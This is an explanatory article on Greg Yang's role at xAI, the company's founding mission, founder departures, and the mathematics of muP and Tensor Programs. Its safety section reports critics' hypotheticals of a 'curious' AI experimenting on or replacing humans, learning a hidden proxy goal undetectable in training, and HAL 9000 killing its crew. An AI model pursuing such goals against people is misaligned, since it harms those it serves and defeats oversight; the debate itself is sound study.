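# Greg Yang and the founding of xAI: the mission, the mathematics of scaling and Grok

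## Greg Yang and xAI, from the 2023 founding to his exit in January 2026

Greg Yang is a mathematician who studies the theory of artificial neural networks, the kind of program behind today's AI, and in particular what happens to them as they grow very large. In 2023 he left Microsoft Research to join the founding team of xAI, which Elon Musk started as a rival to OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. xAI became best known for its chatbot, Grok, but its declared goal was "to understand the true nature of the universe". Yang held a full role there until 20 January 2026.

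Engineers build large AI systems mostly by experiment. They train a network, measure it, change something and train again. Yang had spent years trying to replace some of that work with theorems before he helped found xAI, whose stated purpose was to understand the universe. It isn't obvious that understanding neural networks has much to do with understanding the universe, or that either ambition had much effect on the models xAI released.

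### Yang before xAI

Yang finished a mathematics degree at Harvard in 2018 after leaving twice, once to become a DJ and once to teach himself mathematics. In *Greg Yang* (2023), an episode of Timothy Nguyen's podcast The Cartesian Cafe, he recounted this history and said that his wish to bring about artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI at least as capable as people at most intellectual work, began in 2012. His undergraduate thesis won Harvard's Hoopes Prize, and he received an honorable mention for the Morgan Prize for undergraduate research in mathematics. At Harvard he also befriended the geometer Shing-Tung Yau, a winner of the Fields Medal, the best-known award in mathematics. Nguyen used the heading "Two Fields Medalists are all you need" for the part of the interview about how Yang got his job at Microsoft Research.

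At Microsoft, Yang spent several years developing Tensor Programs, his framework for deriving how a neural network behaves as its layers grow wider without limit. By January 2023 it ran to five highly technical papers. Most of this work interested only theorists, but one result was directly useful to anyone training a very large model.

### Width, learning rate and the price of trial and error

A neural network is a stack of layers, each made of many simple units. A unit takes the numbers from the previous layer, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and passes a number on. A layer's width is the number of units in it. The computation required grows quickly with width, because every unit in one layer usually connects to every unit in the next. Two neighboring layers of 1,000 units have a million weights between them, and two layers of 2,000 have four million.

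Training is the process of finding good weights. The network starts with random ones and makes predictions on examples, and an algorithm then works out, for each weight, how the error would change if that weight were slightly larger. This slope is the gradient. In the simplest version of training, each step applies the rule

new weight = old weight − (learning rate × gradient)

so the learning rate fixes how far each weight moves at every step. If it is too small, training crawls. If it is too large, the steps overshoot, and the error can grow until the run is worthless. An engineer has to pick the learning rate before training begins, and a setting of this sort is a hyperparameter. The size of the initial random weights is another, and so is the schedule on which the learning rate falls during training.

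An engineer can tune a small network by trial and error. Testing every combination of five learning rates and four sizes of initial weights takes twenty training runs, and the engineer keeps the best. Nobody can do that with a model whose single run ties up a large data center for weeks. Tuning a small model and reusing its settings does not help much under the usual way of setting up a network, because the best learning rate shifts as the network gets wider. In *µTransfer*, a Microsoft post explaining the work to a wider audience, the researchers described networks "too expensive to train more than once". They wrote that before their work, they would have expected larger models to be worse tuned because tuning them cost so much.

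Yang's remedy was a set of rules for scaling the initial weights and learning rates with width, called maximal update parametrization, or muP. Under these rules, the best settings for a narrow network stay close to the best settings for a wide one, so an engineer can tune the narrow network, which costs less to train, and copy the settings to the wide one. Yang, Hu and colleagues called this form of hyperparameter transfer muTransfer in *Tensor Programs V*. The paper had ten authors, five at Microsoft and five at OpenAI. Microsoft had sought out OpenAI because it expected the largest models to gain most. Igor Babuschkin, the paper's third author and the first listed from OpenAI, later co-founded xAI with Yang.

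### The announcement of July 2023

The company announced its plans on 12 July 2023 on a web page of a few short paragraphs. xAI (2023) stated its goal in one sentence, without explaining what reaching it would mean, and invited people to question the team two days later at a live audio event on Twitter, the launch Spaces. Musk was to lead the company. The news outlet LatestLY reported that day that the site also listed Yang, Babuschkin, Christian Szegedy, Yuhuai (Tony) Wu, Guodong Zhang, Jimmy Ba, Zihang Dai, Kyle Kosic, Toby Pohlen, Manuel Kroiss and Ross Nordeen.

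These eleven had worked at DeepMind, OpenAI, Google Research, Microsoft Research, Tesla and the University of Toronto. All twelve founders, counting Musk, were men, and most had spent time at Google or at DeepMind, its London-based AI unit, according to Metz and McBride (2023, *Elon Musk unveils A.I. startup with execs from DeepMind and Microsoft*). Ba, among the best known, had written the 2014 paper on Adam with Diederik Kingma. Adam refines the training rule above by adapting the step size for each weight. Metz and McBride described the paper as the most cited in AI.

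The announcement listed methods that the team had "collectively" contributed, starting with Adam. It then named batch normalization and layer normalization, which keep the numbers inside a network in a steady range during training, and the discovery of adversarial examples, which are inputs altered very slightly to make a network give wrong outputs. A second, more specialized group included muTransfer and autoformalization, the automatic translation of ordinary mathematics into a form a computer can check. The founders also claimed a part in well-known systems, including DeepMind's AlphaCode, which writes programs, and OpenAI's GPT-4.

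The announcement's "collectively" covers work done with people who did not join xAI, including Kingma and eight of the ten people who wrote the muTransfer paper. The other two were among xAI's founders: Yang, the theorist who had developed the method, and a co-author from the OpenAI side of the project. xAI therefore had the knowledge to use muTransfer from the first day. It is unclear whether the company planned to, because the announcement described the founders' past work and made no promise about how they would train their own models.

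The page also named an adviser, Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, a group that warns of existential dangers from AI. Musk had voiced similar fears. In March 2023 he signed a call to pause training of the most powerful systems, and that same month he and Jared Birchall, who runs his family office, incorporated xAI. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn and of a competing AI startup, told Metz and McBride that he looked "a little bit askance" at someone who called for a pause while speeding up his own effort.

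Musk attracted such people partly with money. He offered them equity in a company that he himself valued at $20 billion before its launch, people familiar with the talks told the news site Semafor, so each 1% in stock options amounted on paper to a signing bonus of $200 million. Several recruits also had a scientific aim that was narrower than understanding the universe. Szegedy had led a Google project to build an "automated mathematician", and Wu had told The New York Times that he wanted to "solve mathematics" with a machine that could work out theorems by itself. Yang hinted that xAI would build an AI to help people grasp the mathematical laws of the universe, and he recruited on Twitter: "Any mathematician/theorist excited about this needs to DM me!"

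In 2023, Alex Kontorovich, a mathematician at Rutgers University, told Semafor that AI could not yet do the reasoning that advanced theorems require, partly for lack of training data. He estimated that about 10 million lines of mathematics existed in machine-checkable form, compared with the trillions of lines of ordinary language used to train ChatGPT. xAI could have tried to fill that gap, but Semafor's reporter doubted that Musk would have the patience and predicted that he would not pay an elite team for long to think up lofty theories without results.

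### From benefit corporation to a unit of SpaceX

Musk set up X.AI Corp. in Nevada as a benefit corporation, a for-profit company that commits itself to serving the public as well as its shareholders. SilverFlume's *Filing History* (2023), from the state's business register, dates its formation to 9 March 2023. For a short while, this legal form bound xAI to a stated aim, quoted by the technology site The Decoder, to "create a material positive impact on society and the environment". That aim was different from the one on xAI's website. It would suit almost any business and has no connection with science. Nevada law required xAI to have an outsider assess its record against the aim every year and to publish a report.

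By May 2024 xAI had given up its status as a public benefit corporation, leaving only the founders' word to hold it to its mission. The company did not announce the change, which became public the following year when CNBC reported it from state records, according to MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada*. The timing was awkward because Musk was in a lawsuit with OpenAI and had long criticized it for setting up a for-profit arm.

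Musk combined xAI with the social network X, formerly Twitter, in March 2025, and SpaceX, his rocket company, bought the merged company in February 2026. Musk presented the purchase as a step toward running AI models in data centers on satellites. Skeptics saw it as a way to pay for xAI's chips and electricity, according to Nolan (2026) in *X-odus*. The Chinese technology site DoNews, on its *xAI* page, valued SpaceX and xAI together at $1.25 trillion.

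The company was called xAI throughout Yang's time on the staff. In May 2026 Musk said that xAI would cease to exist as a separate company and become SpaceXAI, and it took that name in July. On 4 October he agreed, in reply to a user on X, to change the name again to SpaceXSI, according to Reuters' *Musk says he will rename SpaceXAI to SpaceXSI* (2026). President Donald Trump had just told the United Nations that the US government would replace the word "artificial" with "super", and the new S stands for "super" (Frank, *Why SpaceXAI Is Rebranding As SpaceXSI*, 2026). The full name is now SpaceX Super Intelligence.

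### The founders leave

Kosic was the first to leave, returning to OpenAI in April 2024, about a month before xAI announced a $6 billion funding round. Fortune (2024) found that the slides shown to investors had featured him prominently as a founding member. Szegedy left in February 2025. Babuschkin left that August to start a venture capital firm, which left Yang as the only co-author of the muTransfer paper still at xAI.

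The other was Yang, who wrote on X on 20 January 2026 that he was stepping down after a diagnosis of Lyme disease and would stay on as an informal adviser (Bloomberg Law, *xAI Co-Founder Yang Leaves Musk’s Startup After Lyme Diagnosis*, 2026).

Seven more founders then left within about seven weeks, leaving only Musk. Wu, who led work on reasoning, announced his exit on 9 February, and Ba, who led research and safety, announced his the next day. Headlines that week reported that half the founders, six of twelve, had left, but the twelve included Musk. Five of the eleven people he had recruited remained. Pohlen left before the end of February, Zhang on 12 March and Dai around the same time as Zhang. DoNews reported Kroiss's departure on 26 March and Nordeen's four days later.

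On the day Zhang left, Musk wrote that xAI "was not built right first time around" and that he was rebuilding it from the foundations. Bloomberg Law's *Musk Pledges to Rebuild xAI as Another Co-Founder Departs* (2026) reported the remark alongside the series of departures that had followed the SpaceX merger. The remark reads as a criticism of the organization the founders had built, though Musk had led it throughout and did not say what was wrong with it.

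The departing cofounders who spoke publicly were warmer. Ba thanked Musk and, as quoted by Nolan, promised to "continue to stay close as a friend of the team". According to The Decoder (2026), he also predicted that self-improving AI systems would probably be running within a year and said he wanted "to recalibrate my gradient on the big picture". Wu looked forward to what small teams could do with AI, according to The Business Standard's *Half of xAI cofounders exit as Musk prepares for public offering*. These farewells are some evidence that people parted on good terms, but they come from only a few of the eleven, and anyone holding equity in a company preparing to go public has a reason to be polite. Nolan wrote that the exact reasons for the departures were unclear and mentioned reports of tension inside xAI over technical demands and the pace of product development.

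Yang's exit is weak evidence about any of this. He left about two weeks before the merger and kept a tie to the company, so it would be a stretch to say that the rebuilding forced him out or that he opposed it.

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, called xAI "kind of a failure" because its founding team had left, TechSpot reported in June (*Yann LeCun says xAI is "kind of a failure"*, 2026). That judgment seems too quick, since founders can leave after doing what they came to do. In August, Musk himself reportedly told the staff of Cursor, a maker of AI coding tools that SpaceX had just bought for $60 billion, that xAI had "fallen behind". Pearl's *Not ‘Used to Losing’* (2026) summarizes the original story in The Information, which relied on five anonymous insiders.

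Three of xAI's founders, Zhang, Dai and Kroiss, launched Epochal on 24 November 2026. The company aims to teach AI to predict events by having it replay thirty years of the web one day at a time, without access to later material. Zhang put in $100 million of his own money, according to *Three xAI Co-Founders Launch Epochal With $100 Million* (Faisal, 2026). Yang is not one of Epochal's founders, and his most recent publicly known position is the advisory role he announced in January 2026.

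## What Yang and the other founders said the mission meant

The founders had a chance to explain xAI's one-sentence goal at the launch Spaces. Musk opened the event by saying that the company's purpose in building AGI was "just trying to understand the universe", according to *Elon Musk asks why there's no 'massive evidence of aliens'* (McBride and Metz, 2023). The founders then introduced themselves, talked among themselves and took questions. *Elon Musk says xAI will examine universe, work with Twitter and Tesla* (Dang and Hu, 2023) reported that the event lasted 90 minutes and called the conversation "often meandering".

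The written record of the event is a machine-made transcript with few speaker labels and many mishearings. "Tensor Programs" appears as "TensorFlow Gramps", and Guodong Zhang's first name as "Squadron". The introductions are easy to attribute because the founders gave their names. Much of the later discussion is harder to attribute, and it is uncertain who made some of the most interesting remarks about the mission.

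### Yang introduces himself

Yang traced his interest in AI to his time away from Harvard as a DJ, when he was also puzzling over free will, the limits of computation and what quantum physics has to do with reality. By the end of that time, he wanted to make AGI happen. He wanted to make something smarter than himself and keep improving it, so that he could see more of "our fundamental reality" than he could in his current form.

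Mathematics came second, as the means. Yang had concluded that it was the language underlying all of science, so he started again from introductory textbooks and worked up to algebraic geometry, topology and category theory. He wanted to be able to talk with any mathematician in the world for thirty minutes and understand their contributions, and he thought he had reached that goal.

He then compared the science and mathematics of neural networks with physics at the turn of the 20th century, when quantum physics and general relativity were arriving. McBride and Metz reported this as a comparison with the current state of AI development, but Yang was talking more narrowly about theory. Physicists around 1900 had measurements that existing laws could not explain, and new mathematics eventually explained them. Engineers in 2023 could likewise measure a great deal about neural networks that nobody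 could derive. The comparison is a hope about where the theory is going, since a field can have many unexplained measurements without being close to a theory that explains them.

Yang ended by saying that he was excited about creating an AI as good as himself, or better, at producing new mathematics and science. He had combined the same two ambitions in a Twitter post that week. He wrote that major progress in AI would depend on a mathematical "theory of everything" covering large neural networks, and that the resulting AI would let everyone understand "our mathematical universe in ways unimaginable before". The newsletter *A Small Step Toward a Big Goal* (Knight, 2023) quoted the post but misnamed him Greg Wang.

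Yang borrowed the phrase "theory of everything" from physics, where it means a single theory that covers all the forces, including gravity, and used it much more narrowly. On his homepage from his time at xAI, he defined a theory of everything for large-scale deep learning as one that would give the optimal way to scale neural networks and an understanding of them robust enough to "guide safety and alignment efforts". Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intend.

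According to the post, then, a theory of neural networks would lead to a better AI, which would lead to a better understanding of the universe. Either step could fail. The theory might make training cheaper without producing an AI that can do original mathematics, or the AI might do original mathematics that few people can follow.

### Three projects under one slogan

Most of the founders who spoke about the mission had in mind an AI that does science. Szegedy gave the fullest argument. He said mathematics is the language of pure logic, so an AI that reasoned at a high level in it would show that it understood things and was not just imitating people. The same ability would help with programming and, in the long run, physics. Wu said that at xAI he wanted to combine Minerva, a Google system that scored above the average high school student on mathematics exams, with autoformalization, which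 puts mathematics into a form that computers can check.

Checking matters because a language model learns by predicting text, so it tends to reproduce what people have written, including their errors. Musk's example, later in the discussion, was the old belief that the sun goes around the earth, which a model trained on the writing of that time would have repeated. Mathematics offers a solution because a computer can verify a proof regardless of what most people think. One of the founders said xAI would start there and then try to extend the method to "fuzzier areas", where no such check exists. This was the most concrete research plan anyone gave at the event, but it was incomplete. Physics is one of those areas, since a computer can check a derivation but only an experiment can show whether the theory describes the world.

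In other remarks, the founders treated neural networks themselves as the thing to understand. Zhang said that he wanted to train good models and also to learn how they behave and scale. Another founder, unidentified in the transcript, said that xAI would work in the short run on fairly well-understood deep learning, but that "we aren't just supposed to build, we're also supposed to understand". Yang had spent most of his career trying to understand neural networks. This is a modest reading of a mission to understand the universe, but it is the one on which the founders already had results.

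One speaker suggested that studying the mathematics of neural networks could give physicists new perspectives on questions such as quantum gravity. He said that the mathematics of a large network with no nonlinearities is roughly classical random matrix theory, which has many connections with gauge theory and high-energy physics.

In most networks, a unit applies a simple function to its total before passing the number on, for example replacing any negative number with zero. That function is the nonlinearity. Without it, each layer only multiplies its input by a table of weights, or matrix, and the whole network reduces to

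output = W_L × … × W_2 × W_1 × input

where W_1 is the matrix of the first layer and W_L that of the last. Since the weights start out random, an untrained network of this kind is a product of large random matrices.

The eigenvalues of a matrix are the factors by which it stretches or flips space along certain directions. If a symmetric matrix with n rows is filled with independent random numbers whose average is zero and whose variance is 1/n, its eigenvalues settle into a fixed pattern as n grows. In this pattern, the density at any value x between −2 and 2 is √(4 − x²)/(2π). This is the semicircle law, which Yang lists among the classical results that Tensor Programs recovers as special cases.

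Physicists use gauge theories to describe the forces between particles. In the theory of the strong force, which binds atomic nuclei, the fields are three-by-three matrices. Gerard 't Hooft showed in 1974 that the theory becomes simpler if you replace the three with a number N and let N grow without limit, which is similar to letting a network's width grow without limit. Physicists also use large random matrices to add up all the ways of assembling a surface from small polygons, which gives them a toy model of quantum gravity in two dimensions.

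The link between random matrices and physics is therefore real and decades old. The new contribution would be a fact about nonlinear or trained networks that physicists did not already know. The speaker offered none, and he called the idea speculative, saying that he saw some patterns but had nothing concrete to say.

The speaker was very probably Yang. A forum thread titled *Elon Musk Announces xAI* reproduces a summary of the event that names Yang as the founder who said xAI's mathematics could open new perspectives on the "Theory of Everything". The thread credits the summary to xAI, but the wording sounds like an outsider's, so the summary is not conclusive on its own. The speaker also mentioned his own work on the mathematics of large neural networks, which fits Yang's introduction better than anyone else's. Four months later Yang made nearly the same comparison under his own name. In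 the abstract of a talk at the Fields Institute in Toronto, *The unreasonable effectiveness of (nonlinear) random matrix theory in artificial intelligence* (2023), he described Tensor Programs as a random matrix theory that includes nonlinearities, and compared this extension to the step from a matrix to a neural network.

If the speaker was Yang, he ranked the physics below building a really smart agent that helps people understand the universe. He began the remark by calling such an agent "definitely the North Star" and offered the physics as one more perspective, so the remark is not evidence that he joined xAI to work on quantum gravity.

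### The complaint that the mission was vague

Someone at the event raised the criticism that xAI's vision statement was "vague and ambitious and not concrete enough". Musk answered that understanding the universe is the entire purpose of physics, so the goal was really clear. He then listed dark energy, the nature of gravity and the Fermi paradox (the puzzle of why a universe almost 14 billion years old shows no sign of aliens) as open questions. He later shortened the mission to "What the hell is really going on?"

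The mission to understand the universe identifies a subject but not a specific task. A cosmologist and a particle physicist could both say they were trying to understand the universe, but neither could tell from that phrase what to do next or when to stop. Musk came closest to giving a criterion when he said that nothing should count as AGI until it had solved at least one fundamental question.

Other founders answered with plans for how the company would work. They wanted a small team with a lot of computing power per person, so that people could run large experiments freely. They expected to share news of a first release within weeks. One added that understanding the universe included making it easy for the public to understand, which meant releasing tools early. These plans were sensible, but they would have been equally sensible at an AI company with a different mission.

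Some of the founders' reasons for joining could also have applied to other AI companies. Kosic said that the biggest danger of AI was "monopolization by a couple of entities" and that he welcomed more competition. Pohlen looked forward to building products that would benefit all members of society, and Ba looked forward to general-purpose machines for solving humanity's hardest problems. Babuschkin's reason was closer to the company's slogan. He had worked briefly at the Large Hadron Collider and said that understanding the universe had always been a passion of his.

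Knight suspected that xAI's "reality-bending rhetoric" was mainly a way to attract scarce talent. He also noted that much recent progress in AI had come from making existing systems bigger, which does not require understanding the universe or even the systems themselves. The introductions partly support him, since a grand aim clearly appealed to people like Yang and Babuschkin. A recruiting message can also be sincere, but even the people this one recruited did not agree on what it meant.

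### Musk's case for a curious AI

Musk also meant the mission to make AI safe. He set out the idea at a separate Twitter event on the Wednesday of launch week, according to Dezeen's *Elon Musk launches xAI startup "to understand reality"*, and returned to it on the Friday. He said then that an AI would be safest if its makers built it to be "maximally curious and truth-seeking" (Fortune, 2023).

Musk's argument starts from the belief that AGI is coming anyway, which leaves him a choice between watching and taking part. Whoever builds it has to give it some aim. Musk objected to the obvious choice, a set of moral rules, for two reasons. First, somebody has to decide whose morality to use. Second, a system that has learned what is good has also learned what is bad, and a small change could flip it from one to the other. Musk called this the Waluigi problem, after the villainous counterpart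 of Luigi in Nintendo's video games.

He therefore wanted an aim that could not turn into its opposite. He thought truth qualified because physics has no opposite: "There's not like not physics." An AI with this aim would try to shrink the gap between its beliefs and reality. It would try to understand the universe and look for whatever was interesting in it. Musk said that humanity is more interesting than its absence, just as Earth with people on it is more interesting than Mars, so the AI would try to keep humanity around.

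Musk also cited the film *2001: A Space Odyssey* to warn that nobody should force an AI to lie. In the film, the computer HAL 9000 has orders to take its crew to an alien monolith but also to hide the monolith from them, and it resolves the conflict by deciding to deliver them dead.

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, replied within days in *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023). He agreed that fixing one culture's values into an AI would be creepy, and thought that understanding the universe would be an admirable goal for an AI. But he objected to making that goal the whole safety strategy, because he thought it would not work and would be bad if it did.

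A curious AI would be bad because finding something interesting is different from wishing it well. Alexander's example was the fruit fly, which fascinates plenty of researchers, though he noted that their curiosity "rarely ends well" for the insects. A curious AI might let half of humanity flourish and make the other half suffer as a control group. It might learn all it wanted about happy people and then lose interest in them. It might scan everyone and study simulations because that was more efficient, or replace people with a creature it found more interesting.

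This objection identifies the weak step in Musk's argument. He compared humanity with nothing, or with Mars, and humanity is easily more interesting than either. But an AI that wanted the universe to be as interesting as possible would compare humanity, living freely and using up land and energy, with everything else it could do with the same resources. Musk's argument doesn't show that humanity would be more interesting than all of those alternatives.

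Alexander thought the plan would not work, for a reason that applies to every AI company. Developers shape an AI's aims by rewarding some behaviors and punishing others, but many different aims produce the same behavior during training. Suppose an AI is rewarded for acting curious and goes off to discover lost cities and probe distant moons. It might have learned curiosity as people understand it, or it might equally have learned to maximize its knowledge of where every atom in the solar system is, which is easiest if the solar system is empty. Its developers could not tell which from its behavior in training.

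He also disputed the Waluigi problem. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT hard to reject Nazism, and he had never seen this turn the model into a Nazi. If such reversals did happen, he argued, a curious AI could turn into one that loved boring things and hated interesting ones. Musk's point about physics does not answer this argument, because the AI's attitude toward the truth is what has to stay fixed. Even if physics has no opposite, a system can know the truth and conceal it or not care about it.

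Alexander preferred, for the time being, an AI that follows orders, because its owner could order it to be curious and still tell it to stop. He acknowledged that this leaves the person giving the orders with a great deal of power. Musk was trying to avoid making himself a dictator, but Alexander pointed out that choosing the AI's permanent goal also means deciding for everyone, and is harder to reverse.

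Neither Musk nor xAI appears to have answered the essay, but Musk extended his argument on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in 2026. He now said that people would not control something vastly more intelligent than themselves, so the best they could do was give it good values. Understanding the universe required intelligence and, he thought, consciousness, so an AI with that mission would spread both. It would also be curious about where humanity was going. If robots replaced people, he thought, the robots would be less interesting because they are all the same.

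Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, was unpersuaded by the interview, which he discussed in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk* (2026). He argued that the goal of understanding the universe doesn't require the mind that understands it to be human. An AI that wanted to know where humanity would go could most easily settle the question by ensuring that humanity went nowhere, and an AI that disliked identical robots could build different ones. He also read HAL's story differently, as a case of a machine giving people what they asked for instead of what they wanted. On that reading, the film is a warning about plans like Musk's, which give a powerful system a simple goal and trust it to interpret that goal kindly.

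Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, reached much the same conclusion as Alexander. In *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they wrote that nobody knows how to engineer exact desires into an AI. They added that if somebody did build a superintelligence that cared about truth above all, it would be lethal, because happy and free people are not an efficient means of producing truths. One can accept this without sharing their general pessimism about AI. Musk's critics disagree about how hard it is to make AI safe, but they all argue that an AI could value knowledge without valuing people.

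Musk also told the launch audience that AI needed a regulator, much as a game needs a referee, and that a delay of six months or a year would be worthwhile if it made AGI safe. Hendrycks was an adviser to xAI, and his Center for AI Safety disclosed in its newsletter that week that he had no financial stake in the company and took a token salary of $1. The center wrote that xAI's likely effect on AI risk was unclear, because another leading developer might intensify competition, but Musk might also put his resources into reducing the danger.

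### Safety through understanding the machine

In his introduction, Yang did not take up Musk's argument about what the AI should want. His homepage is instead about what the AI's builders should know, and it lists safety as one of the reasons to want a theory of neural networks.

A founder at the launch, again unidentified, argued for this approach by comparing AI to rockets. He said aerospace engineers probably cannot build a safe rocket without understanding how it works, and xAI would take the same view of AI. He called understanding the inner workings of advanced AI probably the most ambitious project there is, and said it fitted the company's mission. He also expected the risks to change as AI advanced, so the safety plan would have to change too.

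The analogy avoids Alexander's first objection, since it does not depend on what a curious machine would do with people. It also partly answers his second, because if developers cannot tell which aim an AI has learned, one remedy is to look inside it. Engineers know how a rocket's thrust changes with the size of its engine, and they can also find the cracked seal that is about to destroy a particular rocket. Yang's theory of scaling, however, resembles the first kind of knowledge, and Alexander's problem calls for something more like the second.

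By 2026 Musk had moved partway toward the engineers' view. According to Mowshowitz, Musk recommended interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a trained network, and praised xAI's competitor Anthropic for its work on it. He still expected people to lose control of AI eventually.

Yang's language about the future was more confident. In the Fields Institute abstract, he told mathematicians that the open questions in his theory are an area where they "have direct control over the future of intelligence". He meant influence over how people build AI, and he did not explain there how that would lead to control over a finished system smarter than its makers. Yang did not express Musk's views on curiosity, regulation or the loss of human control in these statements. He said only that AGI was approaching, that he wanted to help build it, and that a mathematical theory of neural networks should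 help make it safe.

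## The mathematics of scaling and how it has been tested

Yang brought to xAI a method called muP, which predicts how a network's settings should change as it gets wider. In the muTransfer paper, Yang and colleagues trained small image-recognition networks at widths from 256 to 8,192. Without muP, the best learning rate shifted by roughly a factor of ten, and the best rate for the narrowest network worked very badly in the widest. With muP, the best rate at width 128 was also the best at width 8,192.

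### Why the learning rate has to shrink

Suppose a layer of n units feeds another layer of n units, and an engineer trains the network with Adam. Adam divides each gradient by a running average of its recent size, so every weight moves by about the learning rate, η, at each step, whatever the size of its gradient.

Each unit in the second layer adds up n products of an input and a weight. If the inputs have a typical size of 1, each product changes by about η. Random changes would mostly cancel out, and the total would move by only about η√n. But training computes the change in each weight from the very input that the weight multiplies, so the changes tend to push the total in the same direction:

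change in the unit's total ≈ η × n

At a fixed learning rate η, doubling a network's width n doubles how much each training step changes its output. To keep that change the same size, η has to shrink in proportion to 1/n. An engineer who finds that 0.01 works best at width 256 and wants to train at width 4,096, which is 16 times as wide, should use 0.01/16, or 0.000625.

The initial weights are random and their contributions mostly cancel, so their typical size should shrink more slowly, as 1/√n. In a very wide network, each weight therefore moves by a tiny fraction of its starting value, but thousands of coordinated movements still change the layer's output as much as in a narrow network.

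Only some layers should have their learning rate divided by n. The first layer of a language model stores a list of numbers for each word, which the model looks up directly without adding up n inputs. Updates to this layer do not grow with width, so its learning rate should stay fixed. If it were also divided by n, a wide model would barely learn its representations of words. The output layer needs the 1/n learning rate and smaller initial weights than usual. muP is the full set of these rules, and applying only some of them changes the best values of the other settings.

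The muTransfer paper argued for the Adam rules informally and promised a formal treatment, which *Tensor Programs IVb* (2023) supplied the month after xAI's launch. That October, *A Spectral Condition for Feature Learning* (Yang, Simon and Bernstein, 2023) replaced the list of rules with a single condition. The paper lists xAI as Yang's affiliation.

The condition concerns the spectral norm of a matrix, which is the largest factor by which the matrix can lengthen a vector. For the weight matrix of each layer, and also for the update that training makes to it, the spectral norm should be of the order of

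√(number of outputs / number of inputs)

A vector of n entries, each of size 1, has length √n. A layer with 1,024 inputs and 4,096 outputs must therefore turn a vector of length 32 into one of length 64, stretching it by a factor of about 2. If the numbers of inputs and outputs are equal, the factor is 1. The update only has to be of the order of this factor, so it can be, say, a hundredth of that size, as long as the fraction does not depend on width. An Adam update whose entries all have size η and line up with the input stretches the input by about ηn, so η must again shrink as 1/n. Yang, Simon and Bernstein proved that no other scaling of the spectral norm is equivalent to muP.

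### What Tensor Programs proves

These arguments cover a step or so of training, and Tensor Programs makes them rigorous for any fixed number of steps. It treats a network's computation, including its training, as a program that multiplies vectors by matrices and applies simple functions to their entries. Yang proved that as the network's width grows without limit, the entries of each vector behave like independent draws from a single probability distribution, which can be calculated step by step. Averages over the entries and the network's output both converge to fixed numbers.

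The framework dates from February 2019, according to the history of the series in Yang and Hu (2020), *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*. By April 2019 it was clear that the framework could describe a whole training run, but the original paper was so hard to read that Yang spent the first three papers of the series rebuilding the foundation.

Theorists already had an infinite-width limit, the neural tangent kernel, published in 2018. In that limit, the network's features, the quantities its hidden layers compute from an input, stay almost exactly as the random initial weights set them. Training only changes how the network combines these features. The network therefore behaves like a linear model, which makes the mathematics much easier, and theorists could prove that training reaches the lowest possible error. But practical networks do learn features, and a language model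 that couldn't learn them would gain little from pretraining, the long first stage of training on general text. muP leads to a different limit, in which the features in every layer change as much as they can without growing without bound.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Global Convergence and Rich Feature Learning in L-Layer Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, recovered part of the older guarantee for muP. They proved that the features of an infinitely wide network can change substantially in training and still remain linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. So if training settles down, it does so at the lowest possible training error. They did not prove that training will settle down, and low training error does not ensure good performance on new data. The paper, from March 2025, also lists Yang at xAI.

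### The experiments of 2022

The muTransfer paper tested muP on language models that were well known at the time, including BERT-large, which had 350 million parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). The researchers built a version with 13 million parameters, tried 256 combinations of six settings on it and copied the best combination to BERT-large. The search took about as much computation as training BERT-large once. With the copied settings, BERT-large had a test loss (a measure of prediction error) of 1.683, compared with 1.731 for a well-tuned published version. When the researchers copied settings without using muP, training diverged.

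They then moved to a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion parameters. They shrank its width from 4,096 to 256, which left about 40 million parameters, and ran 467 trials on short stretches of text. These trials used about 7% as much compute as training the large model. With the settings copied from the small model, the large model reached a loss of 1.98, compared with 2.03 for a rerun with the original settings, and it roughly matched a GPT-3 model twice its size.

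This comparison does not isolate the effect of muP. The rerun mistakenly used a different way of tracking the positions of words, which the researchers discovered afterwards. It also used 16-bit arithmetic, while the new model was trained in more precise 32-bit arithmetic because it had repeatedly diverged in 16-bit. Either difference could explain some of the improvement. The experiment does show that settings found on a model 168 times smaller could train the large one well without further tuning.

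A smaller experiment on German-to-English translation was better controlled. The researchers gave direct tuning and muTransfer the same amount of computation, enough to try 5 combinations of settings on the full model or 64 on a model a quarter as wide, and repeated the whole search 25 times. The median translation score was slightly higher with muTransfer, at 35.33 compared with 35.00. The 25th-percentile score was 35.27 with muTransfer and 33.62 with direct tuning, so the main advantage of muTransfer was a much lower risk of a bad result.

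Some settings, including weight decay and dropout, did not transfer. Engineers use these two to stop a network from memorizing its training data. According to the paper, they depend on the amount of data, which muP does not account for.

### Why does transfer work?

*Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer* (Kosson, Welborn and colleagues, 2025) reports that variants of muP have since become common in language models with published recipes. Why muP works is less settled. Keeping the effect of each training step the same size as the network widens does not guarantee that the best learning rate stays the same. For muTransfer to be useful, the best rate also has to settle at widths where the network is still improving, because if both settled together, nobody would need the larger network. The muTransfer paper called this earlier settling of the learning rate a theoretical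 puzzle and left it open.

The first proof that the best learning rate settles came in November 2025, five years after Yang and Hu introduced muP. Hayou (2025), in *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP*, studied networks without nonlinearities, which makes the output a polynomial in the learning rate. After one training step, every term in η², η³ and so on fades away as the network widens, and only the term in η survives. For a single training example whose inputs have a typical size of 1, the best learning rate then approaches

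1 / (number of trained layers)

whatever the width. The gap between the best rate at width n and this limit shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n. Under the standard setup, the best rate sinks toward zero. For later steps, Hayou used a theorem from Tensor Programs to show that the best rate still converges, but without giving a formula or a speed.

Hayou had worked with Yang before. The proof gives firmer support to an important part of the theory, but it covers only linear networks trained by plain gradient descent. Hayou also saw transfer in experiments with nonlinear networks and Adam. The proof also keeps the number of training steps fixed while the width grows without limit, whereas large language models have widths in the thousands and are trained for far more steps than that.

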